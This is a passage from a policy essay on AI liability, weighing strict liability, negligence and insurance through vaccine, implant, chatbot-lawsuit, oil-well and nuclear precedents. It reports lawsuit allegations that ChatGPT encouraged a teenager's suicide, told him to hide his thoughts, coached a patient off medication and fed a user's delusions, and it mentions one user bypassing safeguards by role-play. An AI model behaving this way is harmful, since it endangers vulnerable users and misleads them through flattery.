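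A similar fund would be harder to set up for AI. Doctors knew enough about the side effects of childhood vaccines for officials to list them in a table, and regulators had approved each vaccine before it went on sale. Nobody has a comparable list of the injuries that a general-purpose model might cause. Without one, each claim would involve the sort of dispute over causation that the table avoids.

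### Benefits that the maker cannot charge for

Liability easily deterred vaccine makers, partly because they earned so little of their product's value. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect other children, but the manufacturer can't charge those children's families for the protection. According to a report from the National Academies, this benefit to society is larger than the benefit to the individual. Manufacturers also make few repeat sales, because a good vaccine protects people for years. Governments bought about 40 to 50% of the doses of many childhood vaccines at reduced prices, according to the National Research Council.

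Suppose a product is worth $500m in total. Its maker earns $50m of that, and the other $450m goes to users and to people who never bought it. Even with every reasonable precaution, the product causes $100m of expected harm. Society is $400m better off with the product under any liability rule, but whether the maker profits depends on the rule.

| | Maker | Injured people | Everyone else | Total |
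|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold under strict liability | −$50m | $0, after compensation | +$450m | +$400m |
| Sold under negligence | +$50m | −$100m | +$450m | +$400m |
| Not sold | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under strict liability the company would lose $50m by selling the product, so it withdraws the product and society loses the $400m. Under negligence the careful company owes nothing and keeps selling, but the injured people bear the $100m themselves, which is a serious drawback. With the 1986 Act, Congress tried to avoid both outcomes by keeping vaccines on sale and paying the injured from a tax.

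Strict liability stops a product whenever its expected harm is greater than the maker's earnings, but society is better off without the product only when the expected harm is greater than its total value. In the example, strict liability gives the wrong result whenever expected harm is between $50m and $500m. A negligence rule can give the wrong result above $500m. If expected harm were $600m, a careful company would still earn its $50m while society lost $100m, unless a court held that selling the product at all was careless.

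The company could try charging more. If it could collect another $50m from its users, it would break even under strict liability, and the users would in effect insure one another. Lederle did something like this when it raised its price. But the company can charge only its customers, not the other people its product protects indirectly. A higher price may lead some customers to go without the product, which would leave those other people less protected too.

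Defenders of strict liability can reply, as the court did in the 1880 English case *Powell v. Fall*, that a dangerous machine that cannot earn enough to pay for its damage "ought to be suppressed". That makes sense if the machine's earnings reflect its value to everyone, but in the example they reflect a tenth of it. Ramakrishnan offers vaccines as a real product that liability has probably forced from the market or made scarcer than it should be.

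### Dangerous abilities with public benefits

Ramakrishnan thinks general-purpose AI models are especially likely to create benefits their developers cannot charge for, because people can use them for so many things. For example, a hospital could use a model that is good at finding software flaws to find and repair weaknesses in its records system, which would protect thousands of patients who pay the developer nothing. A criminal could use the same ability to break in. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the criminal's break-ins but earn only a subscription fee for the ones the hospital prevented.

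Considerations on the hospital's side may matter more once many models have the ability, although Ramakrishnan considers AI's overall effect on attack and defence an open question.

Developers can also choose who gets a model first. Anthropic released one powerful recent model to a limited group, including organisations that look after critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly. A supporter of strict liability could fairly say that the rule should encourage this sort of caution, and that it keeps much of the benefit. But early access helps less with small organisations that developers overlook when choosing the first group.

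Liability would also affect how a model behaves after release. If a developer must pay whenever somebody misuses an answer about the safe dose of a common medicine, it has reason to make the model refuse many people who ask for ordinary reasons. Under negligence, it would owe damages only if giving the answer was unjustified. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer might avoid selling chatbots to the public, some of whom have mental health problems, if it could earn as much at less risk by selling to businesses.

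The main counterargument is that the law should deal with harms and benefits separately. The economist Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit the public. In the worked example, a subsidy of just over $50m would keep the product on sale, and the injured would still receive their $100m. This is better in principle than a negligence rule, under which they would get nothing.

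Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what the model does. A developer that receives $1bn a year regardless of its model's behaviour still saves money each time the model refuses a risky request. The government would instead have to pay for particular abilities in particular circumstances, and he doubts that it has the expertise or that a legislature would pass such a scheme. His reply is convincing for millions of everyday questions about medicines or code, but weaker for large and obvious public uses, since a government could pay for hospitals and power companies to test their systems with a model without valuing everything else the model does.

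Ramakrishnan concedes that even under negligence, legal costs and mistaken verdicts may discourage useful releases by developers who have acted reasonably, and he suggests that judges dismiss more of the weaker claims early. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) describes an obstacle to this: a court has the injured person in front of it, but not the people who would suffer if the product changed or disappeared. Negligence allows a court to consider those people's interests, but the vaccine suits suggest that it may give them little weight.

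### Jaw implants and the companies that made the plastic

Liability can also reach a company that never dealt with the injured person. In the 1980s a small firm called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon, a DuPont plastic. Many of the implants broke down inside patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. Large suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for long-term implants. They sold the same plastics to many industries and earned too little from implants to justify the risk.

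Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, used patents to measure how the suits affected invention in medical implants. To avoid blaming the suits for a general slump in invention, they used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in implant patents with the change over the same period in patents for technologies the suits did not affect. For example, using invented figures, if implant patents had fallen by 10% while the comparison group's rose by 20%, they would attribute the gap of 30 percentage points to the suits.

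They found a large fall in innovation in implants, but no significant effect on patents for the polymers themselves. The suppliers bore the new legal risk, but innovation fell among the companies that depended on them. This is strong evidence that liability can discourage invention further down a supply chain. It does not show how many of the missing implants would have helped patients, and some might have failed as the jaw implants did.

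Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It protects companies that supply materials and parts for implants from most lawsuits over the finished device, as long as they met the buyer's specifications and did not make or sell the implant. Courts have sometimes protected suppliers for a similar reason. In a 2012 case that Ramakrishnan cites, the Supreme Court of California doubted that the maker of a non-defective component could insure against unknown dangers in every product that might use it.

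The ARCH Act does the reverse by making the developer liable and exempting most of the businesses that build on its model. This is easier to defend for AI than for plastics, because DuPont did not design the jaw implant and could do little to make it safer. An AI developer can test its model, train it to refuse dangerous requests and, if it keeps the weights private, monitor how customers use it. But if a hospital carelessly builds the model into its own software, the developer can see no more of that work than DuPont could see of how its plastic was used.

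### When liability encourages innovation

The evidence on whether product liability chills innovation is mixed, although policymakers commonly believe that American product liability is onerous and has this effect, as Galasso and Luo note in a 2024 summary of their research. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that higher liability costs went with more research spending when those costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high. A company that expects to pay for injuries can save money by designing a safer product, but if the expected payments are large enough, it can save more by abandoning the product.

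In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that state laws limiting what patients can recover in lawsuits against doctors and hospitals were associated with fewer patents for medical devices, which suggests that liability can also encourage innovation. A likely reason is that doctors who fear being sued buy equipment that makes mistakes less likely, so limiting their liability reduces demand for it.

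This is a problem for a law that exempts the businesses that use AI from liability. Hospitals that must pay for an AI system's mistakes will look for a safer system, which gives developers a commercial reason to build one. The ARCH Act would weaken that incentive in the case of a catastrophe, though hospitals would still face negligence claims.

Lawsuits may affect the release of products more than the research behind them. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) matched lawsuits with new product launches by leading medical device companies. After a suit, both the defendant and other companies in the same device category became less likely to launch new products. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the study found no slowdown in patenting. For AI, this suggests that a lawsuit over one company's medical chatbot might make rivals hold back their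 own while all of them kept developing more capable models. That would be a poor result for anyone who wants liability to slow the development of dangerous AI.

### One model, many uses

Like the polymer suppliers, a model developer sells one product for many uses it does not control. But implants were a minor market for those suppliers, whereas AI models are the main business of several frontier developers. Ramakrishnan notes that the leading AI companies and their cloud partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on next-generation systems. Companies with that much at stake are unlikely to abandon AI because of liability that would have driven a polymer supplier out of implants.

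Wealthy AI developers may still abandon particular uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns $10bn a year from programming tools and $20m from answering patients' medical questions, and that the medical answers carry $100m of expected liability. The developer could easily afford to pay, but it would be $80m better off if it stopped giving the answers. Patients would then lose a service that might be worth far more to them than the $20m they paid.

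Leaving one market would cost an AI developer more than it cost a plastics supplier. DuPont could refuse to supply implant makers without making its plastics less attractive to other buyers. A chatbot that refuses medical questions is less useful, and some customers will move to a rival that answers them. Developers therefore have a reason to keep risky but popular features even when those features don't earn enough directly to justify the risk. This incentive is weakest for a developer that gives away its model's weights, since it may earn nothing from most users.

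## The chatbot lawsuits: what AI companies changed when they were sued

Since October 2024, families in several American states have sued two chatbot companies, Character.AI and OpenAI, over suicides, delusions and other harm that they blame on the products. These suits are the first large group of injury cases over AI chatbots, so they offer early evidence of how AI companies react to liability. Character.AI stopped letting teenagers hold open-ended conversations with its bots. OpenAI added parental controls and withdrew a popular model, but it did not retreat from risky subjects such as medicine. Both companies acted before any of the main cases reached a jury.

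The suits also show how a company's own safety records can help the people suing it, which gives companies a reason not to create such records.

### Garcia and Raine

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had become deeply attached to one of these chatbots before he died by suicide in February 2024. As Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026), Garcia alleged that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when her son wrote about harming himself. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had licensed the technology and hired the founders back.

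In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. This went against the common view that software alone is not a product. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She was deciding only whether Garcia would have a case if her allegations were true, and no jury ever decided whether they were. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others on undisclosed terms.

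Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April. The Raines allege that ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, made him dependent on it, urged him to hide his thoughts from his family and encouraged his suicide (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). They claim that OpenAI was negligent, designed the product defectively, gave inadequate warnings and broke California's law on unfair business practices.

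OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions. Orlins, who is sharply critical of the company, reports in *Objection* that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards by claiming to be inventing a character.

A California court has since grouped *Raine* with 11 similar cases in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the first eight. Five of these concern deaths, and three of the five people who died were adults.

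The number of suits was still growing in late 2026. On 14 October lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, mainly for claiming that harmful products were safe. Florida had sued in June. As Bernard and Hendrix point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), nine state courts are now set to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

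Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company hopes to use the proceedings to resolve all remaining claims against it, including state investigations. In December it announced it would sell its app and business for $24.7m in cash, and a technology licence to Disney for $20m, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Both sales needed a judge's approval. State attorneys general objected to the transfer of users' chat records and asked on 3 December for the sale hearing to be delayed by a week, as Geoghegan reports in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026).

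### What the companies changed

Character.AI announced new safety features for teenagers in December 2024, after two lawsuits, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. That was five months before Judge Conway's ruling, and the larger changes came later.

| Date | Change | What users lost |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces new safety features for teenagers | Probably little, since teenagers could still chat |
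| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT, with alerts to parents when its systems detect signs of acute distress | Some of a teenager's privacy |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to back-and-forth chat for users under 18 | For teenagers, the main service |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from its consumer app | A model that some adults preferred |

The parental controls are the easiest of these changes to defend, because a teenager who wants help with algebra can still get it. But they only work if a parent sets them up, and a teenager who is afraid of his parents may stop confiding in the chatbot and confide in no one. The controls may also miss the emergencies they are meant for. One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls.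 His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that it never alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

Character.AI's limit on teenagers removed the app's benefits along with its hazards. More than 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts belonged to people who had given an age under 18, according to court documents cited in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Some of those teenagers presumably used the app to make up stories, or for harmless company. The lawsuits contain no evidence about them, because satisfied users had no reason to sue. To find out whether the limit left teenagers better off, researchers would have to compare those who lost the service with similar teenagers who kept it, and check where the first group went. Many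 could have switched to another chatbot. Duffy cites a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used chatbots every day.

This change also put some burden on adults. To enforce it, Character.AI developed a tool that tries to identify minors from their conversations and hired another company to check government IDs, as Wilkins describes in *Google Settles With Families Who Say It Killed Their Teen Children*. An age limit would not have protected the three adults in the first San Francisco cases.

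The removal of GPT-4o is harder to judge. Critics thought the model was too agreeable, which is dangerous for delusional people who want a chatbot to confirm their beliefs. But when OpenAI first removed it, in August 2025, the company brought it back within days because paying customers complained. Those customers evidently valued it, and at least some of them probably came to no harm.

Despite the concern raised in the previous section, liability has not stopped OpenAI from answering medical questions. In January 2026, with a dozen suits pending, the company launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for such questions. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

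The lawsuit described in that article could change this. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after allegedly following a plan from ChatGPT to stop taking her medication over about 25 days. Her parents argue that OpenAI should have barred ChatGPT from giving guidance on prescriptions. A ban would have prevented the answers she allegedly received, but it would also stop ChatGPT from telling someone whether to take a pill with food.

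### How much the lawsuits explain

Nobody can show that liability caused these changes. The timing suggests the suits mattered, since OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, but OpenAI had first tried to retire GPT-4o before that suit. The companies were also under pressure from the press, state officials and legislators. The suits prompted California politicians to propose new rules for chatbots, according to the L.A. Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), so some of their effect may have come through the legislature.

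Bad publicity may have influenced the companies more than the prospect of damages. Ramakrishnan quotes a review of several studies which found that lawsuits deter companies more through harm to their reputation than through financial loss. If so, the chatbot cases provide little evidence about whether strict liability would work better than negligence. The Raines accuse OpenAI of both negligence and selling a defective product, so their suit can't separate the effects of the two rules either.

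Most of the injured people in these cases were users of the chatbots. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, observes in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) that harmed users can take their business elsewhere, which gives a company some reason to protect them even without a lawsuit. Non-users have no such influence. One of the San Francisco cases does concern the death of someone other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside her estate's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. But the catastrophes that liability threshold rules are meant to prevent would mostly injure non-users, and a company that responds to its customers'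 complaints might be less careful about protecting other people.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is weak evidence that liability drives companies out of business. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive partly blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But the company was losing $8m to $9m a month, largely on computing power and staff. At that rate, the $44.7m from the two sales would have covered its losses for about five months. The lawsuits may have frightened off investors who would otherwise have funded the company, but there is no way to tell from these figures.

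### Why a company might prefer not to know

When a company tests its product and finds a danger, claimants can use the results as evidence that the product causes a certain kind of injury and that the company knew it, which could expose the company to punitive damages. If the company never runs the test, claimants have no results to use. Ramakrishnan therefore expects any form of liability to discourage developers from investigating their risks.

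The OpenAI suits provide several examples. The Raines say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, a figure that exists only because OpenAI built a way to flag them. Wan's parents rely on the rulebook that OpenAI publishes for its models. The rulebook forbids users to override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives less weight to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach, which Iowa made part of a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

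Safety work can also help a company in court. In *Raine*, OpenAI is relying on its pre-release testing and published safety scorecard. While many of these suits were pending, it also disclosed what its agents had done at Hugging Face, so the fear of creating evidence does not always stop a company from disclosing. That fear may still keep companies from starting some research, and outsiders will seldom hear about those decisions.

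Makers of cars, chemicals and household goods face the same temptation, but federal agencies can order them to test, report or recall their products. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers face no comparable regime. The public also depends unusually heavily on AI developers, because they employ most of the leading experts and hold the newest information. Independent testing organisations rely on developers to give them access voluntarily, and many of their staff used to work for those developers. If a company decides not to investigate whether its model might evade human control, there may be nobody else who can.

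### Which rule makes it worse

Learning that a product is harmful can cost a company more under strict liability than under negligence, because claimants can win by proving only that the product caused the injury. Records showing that the company was careless cost it more under negligence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot does $100m of harm. Claimants have a 20% chance of proving that the chatbot caused it and, separately, a 50% chance of proving that the company was careless. An internal study showing that the chatbot can cause this kind of harm would raise the first chance to 60%, adding $40m to expected damages under strict liability and $20m under negligence. A memo showing that executives ignored a warning would raise the second chance to 90%, adding $8m under negligence and nothing under strict liability.

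| What claimants obtain | Expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither document | $20m | $10m |
| The study | $60m | $30m |
| The memo | $20m | $18m |

The study costs the company $40m under strict liability and $20m under negligence. The memo costs $8m under negligence and nothing under strict liability. In practice it would cost something there too, because evidence of bad conduct can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

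A study can also lead to a repair, and in that case negligence gives the company more reason to do the study than strict liability does. Under strict liability, the study would save the company money only if the repair prevented more than two-thirds of the harm. Under negligence, the repair would also make the company look careful. If it reduced a plaintiff's chance of proving carelessness to 20%, it would have to prevent only about 17% of the harm for the study to save money.

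Ramakrishnan's own example is the release of a model's weights. If a criminal uses a model through the developer's servers, the developer may have logs that connect the model to the crime, but if he runs a downloaded copy, victims may never be able to prove which model he used. A developer that wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to release the weights, even though that is riskier. A jury might hold that choice against the developer under negligence, but under strict liability the choice would not affect whether it was liable.

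### Getting the documents into the open

Lawsuits can also force a company to disclose information it would rather keep private. The law professors Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that negligence does this better than strict liability because claimants have to prove fault. The evidence claimants find can damage a company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan cites a study of car recalls which found that private lawyers had played a direct part in starting some of them.

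He sees some evidence in the OpenAI suits that claimants will look for misconduct even when they don't need to prove it. The Raines allege that Altman moved up GPT-4o's release to beat a Google launch by one day, squeezing months of planned safety testing into a week. Many of the other families suing OpenAI have made similar allegations.

Settlements limit how much the public learns under either rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable injury claims settle before judgment. Wilkins suggests that Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia partly to keep their internal records out of court. That is a guess, but a trial would probably have made more of those records public.

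### Making ignorance expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could penalize developers for not investigating risks. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe damages beyond the victim's loss if it had not disclosed the harm or had not taken reasonable steps to discover it. It could owe still more if it had failed to hire competent, independent experts to check periodically for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for that failure. The developer could also face a further penalty if it had omitted a precaution that a comparable company was using and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

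The extra damages would have to be large, because a company that avoids finding out is less likely to lose in court. In the example above, ignoring any repair, the extra damages would have to exceed $200m, or twice the harm, under either rule before the study became the cheaper choice.

The requirement to hire outside experts looks more practical than the duty to investigate. A court can easily check whether a developer hired anyone, but it would struggle to decide what a study would have found if nobody carried it out. Someone would still have to judge whether the experts were independent, which is difficult because so many have worked for the developers or depend on them for access.

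Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove developers' incentive to avoid learning about their risks. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate those risks, and let independent parties check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

### Small developers and state law

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects to leaving AI liability to the states, and he supported a 2025 proposal for a ten-year federal ban on many state AI regulations. According to Weil's summary, Frazier argues that liability rules that differ between states would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply them consistently.

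Weil replies that the basic principles of negligence are much the same in every state, and that strict liability avoids the problem entirely. Fifty states can regulate a company's conduct in fifty different ways, but strict liability only requires the company to pay for the harm it causes. He also thinks fears about innovation are overstated, because if AI is as valuable as both men believe, investors will still want to fund it when developers have to pay for the damage it does.

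He is right that a company under strict liability would not need a different safety programme for each state, but he exaggerates how uniform the law would be. States could still choose different thresholds, limits on damages and rules for proving what caused an injury. The ARCH Act, for example, leaves each state to fill in its own computing threshold. The nine state suits against OpenAI show that a company can face much the same accusations in many courts at once, but they mainly concern deceptive claims about safety, so they don't test strict liability.

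Weil's essay does not directly address the point about small developers. Strict liability would spare them the cost of following fifty sets of regulations, but it would not make lawsuits cheaper, and a legal bill that OpenAI could easily afford could ruin a start-up. A threshold that covers only the largest developers deals with part of this problem. It would not have helped Character.AI much, because the families suing the company relied on ordinary tort law, which has no exemption for small companies. The ARCH Act would leave those claims in place.

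## Harms larger than the firm can pay: Texas oil wells and nuclear power

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. An AI disaster could cost far more than any developer owns, and a harsher liability rule doesn't increase what the developer can pay. Texas had the same problem with small oil producers and made them buy insurance. Congress made the whole nuclear power industry share the cost of an accident, up to a limit, because one accident could ruin any electricity company.

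### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI developer has $20bn in assets and no insurance, and that its model has a 1% chance of causing $100bn of harm. A precaution costing $300m would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by 0.5% × $100bn, or $500m, so it is worth buying. But because the developer can lose only its $20bn, the precaution cuts its own expected loss by just 0.5% × $20bn, or $100m, and the developer doesn't buy it.

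Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In Steven Shavell's 1986 model, people whose potential liability exceeds their assets take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015) explains that the same reasoning applies to companies. The problem may even encourage companies to stay small, because a small company has few assets to lose and can dissolve before the claims arrive.

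Raising the damages would not help, because a developer that owed $200bn instead of $100bn would still lose at most $20bn. A judgment-proof firm may therefore bear the default liability. The ARCH Act's thresholds start at losses that a large developer could pay, but strict liability alone gives this developer no more reason to prevent a $100bn catastrophe than a $20bn one.

### Whether negligence works better

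Negligence gives the developer in the example a stronger incentive than strict liability does. If a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, buying it frees the developer from all liability, which is worth 1% × $20bn, or $200m. The developer would therefore spend up to $200m on it, compared with $100m under strict liability. It would not spend $300m under either rule.

Ramakrishnan uses this argument against strict liability for catastrophes. He adds that under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin. Under strict liability they can't say that, so people who worry less about risk may end up making the decisions.

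He gives an example of a developer with $5bn in assets whose model might cause $200bn of harm. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The table adds what each choice would cost the developer, assuming that courts apply a known standard of care without mistakes.

| Safety programme | Remaining risk | Programme cost plus expected harm | Developer's cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme | Under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive one |
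|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4,000m | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Basic ($10m) | 1% | $2,010m | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced ($50m) | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| Comprehensive ($200m) | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $200m | $200m |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Under negligence it chooses the advanced one, but only if courts treat that as enough to avoid liability. If courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer goes back to the basic one and accepts the risk of bankruptcy.

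Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes, depending on how closely courts follow the reductions in risk. But on his own figures, the incentive is worth less than the best programme costs. He is right that negligence does better than strict liability here, but neither rule can make a company with $5bn spend $200m to avoid a small chance of losing everything.

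### The Texas bond requirement

Compulsory insurance solves the problem by bringing in an insurer that can pay. Suppose the first developer had to insure against the full $100bn. If the premium equalled the expected loss, it would be $1bn without the precaution and $500m with it, so the developer would spend $300m to save $500m. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the precaution. Otherwise the premium stays at $1bn, which may discourage the activity but doesn't make it safer.

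Texas tried something like this with oil and gas. A producer is supposed to plug a well when it stops pumping, because an unplugged well can pollute groundwater. But a company with few assets could go bankrupt and leave its wells to the state, which calls them orphan wells. A 2001 law required every producer to deposit assets with the state or buy a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay for damage from unplugged wells, up to a fixed amount, if the producer goes out of business. Companies with weak finances or poor safety records could expect to pay more for their bonds.

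Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the bond requirement. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months long before, so he could compare the output of producers that already had bonds with that of similar producers that did not need them yet.

Many small companies left the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”* gives the share of established producers that went out of business each year, counting each year from March to February.

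| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

When the requirement took effect, output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of producers and did not change among the largest 20%. Small companies gave up their better sites at more than three times the usual rate, and most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, but Boomhower thinks its costs to society may have exceeded its benefits.

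Companies going out of business then left about three orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. The decline was concentrated among small drillers, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Blowouts, or uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

These environmental results are less certain than the ones on output because they mostly compare Texas before and after the change. Boomhower checked several against Louisiana, which had no such change. Using Louisiana as a comparison left the fall in orphan wells almost the same and reduced the fall in blowouts to 51%. He estimates that an average orphan well does about $120,000 of damage, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, but warns that the figure depends on strong assumptions.

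The president of a Texas producers' association said that the new requirements and higher costs were pushing many small operators "over the edge" (Lawson, 2003, *TAEP's Mills trying to bring stability to Texas independents*). Supporters of a 2003 bill to soften the law told legislators that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization. Some of these producers may have been careful companies that insurers could not tell apart from careless ones.

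The bonds also cover only a fixed amount. After a later wave of bankruptcies, a campaigner quoted in the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* warned that taxpayers would have to pay to plug abandoned wells. Large companies can avoid some of the cost by selling nearly exhausted wells. A working paper described in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) found that such wells tend to go to smaller, less profitable companies, and that the transfers are associated with greater environmental risks.

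Similarly, an AI developer might avoid paying for harm by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets. It might also borrow against everything it owns, so that lenders, such as the banks that financed its data centres, would take the assets before any victims did. In Texas, the state's claim against an oil producer for environmental costs comes ahead of those of secured lenders. An AI liability law would need a similar rule to put victims ahead of lenders.

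The Texas study is good evidence that companies take more risks when they can't pay for the harm, and that compulsory insurance can reduce those risks. But most of the companies that left were tiny, and larger, safer ones could take over their wells. If a frontier model causes a catastrophe, even the largest developers and their insurers may not have enough money to pay for the harm.

### How the Price-Anderson Act shares the cost

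In the 1950s insurers would not sell enough cover for a serious reactor accident, and electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the current version, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500m of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every company with a large reactor must contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions cover roughly $16bn, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress has undertaken to review any larger loss but has not committed to paying a particular sum.

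After a serious release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences. This makes them strictly liable in effect, although the claims still arise under state law.

If an accident did $5bn of damage, insurance would pay the first $500m, and the owners of about 95 reactors would share the other $4.5bn, at about $47m a reactor. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others run their plants safely. Owners have never had to make these shared payments. The worst US accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71m.

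Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators don't pay for the part of a disaster that exceeds it. The size of the subsidy depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Suppose an accident would do $100bn of damage, leaving $84bn above the cap. The annual subsidy per reactor is worth $840,000 if the yearly chance of such an accident at each reactor is one in 100,000, and $8.4m if it is one in 10,000.

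Defenders of the act can answer that a company with $10bn in assets could not pay $100bn with or without a cap. Under the act, victims can collect $16bn, rather than the $10bn they might get from a bankrupt company. This is a fair defence of pooling the cost but a weaker defence of the $16bn cap, since Congress could require a larger contribution for each reactor.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that capping liability makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. He wants liability to prevent disasters, and a company has no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap. He says this matters less for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make a plant safe but not how to make advanced AI safe. He also thinks that the act and the accompanying regulation have almost entirely stifled nuclear development, so the cap was not enough to make the industry flourish.

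### Trout's version for AI

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, wants to copy much of the nuclear scheme. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. The government would deal with uninsurable risks.

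Trout supports a cap for two main reasons. Without one, premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be too high. And bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap set well above its likely assets, together with compulsory insurance, would make it responsible for more than it is now. He doubts that a cap much above $200bn would make developers more careful, and expects it would only reduce how much AI they develop. Aguirre hopes liability will stop companies from building AGI, so he would probably see that reduction as a reason for a higher cap.

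Compulsory insurance might also correct for overconfidence. The developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for the risk now instead of betting that the disaster will never happen. Requiring every developer to buy insurance would also stop the safer ones from opting out and leaving insurers with only the worst risks.

He hopes that insurers would then behave partly like regulators. Insurers usually have little reason to pay for safety research, because their competitors benefit without contributing. They also risk losing customers if they press them to be more careful. Nuclear insurers in the United States largely avoid these problems by pooling their money in a single organization, American Nuclear Insurers, which sends engineers to inspect plants and shares its recommendations with the operators.

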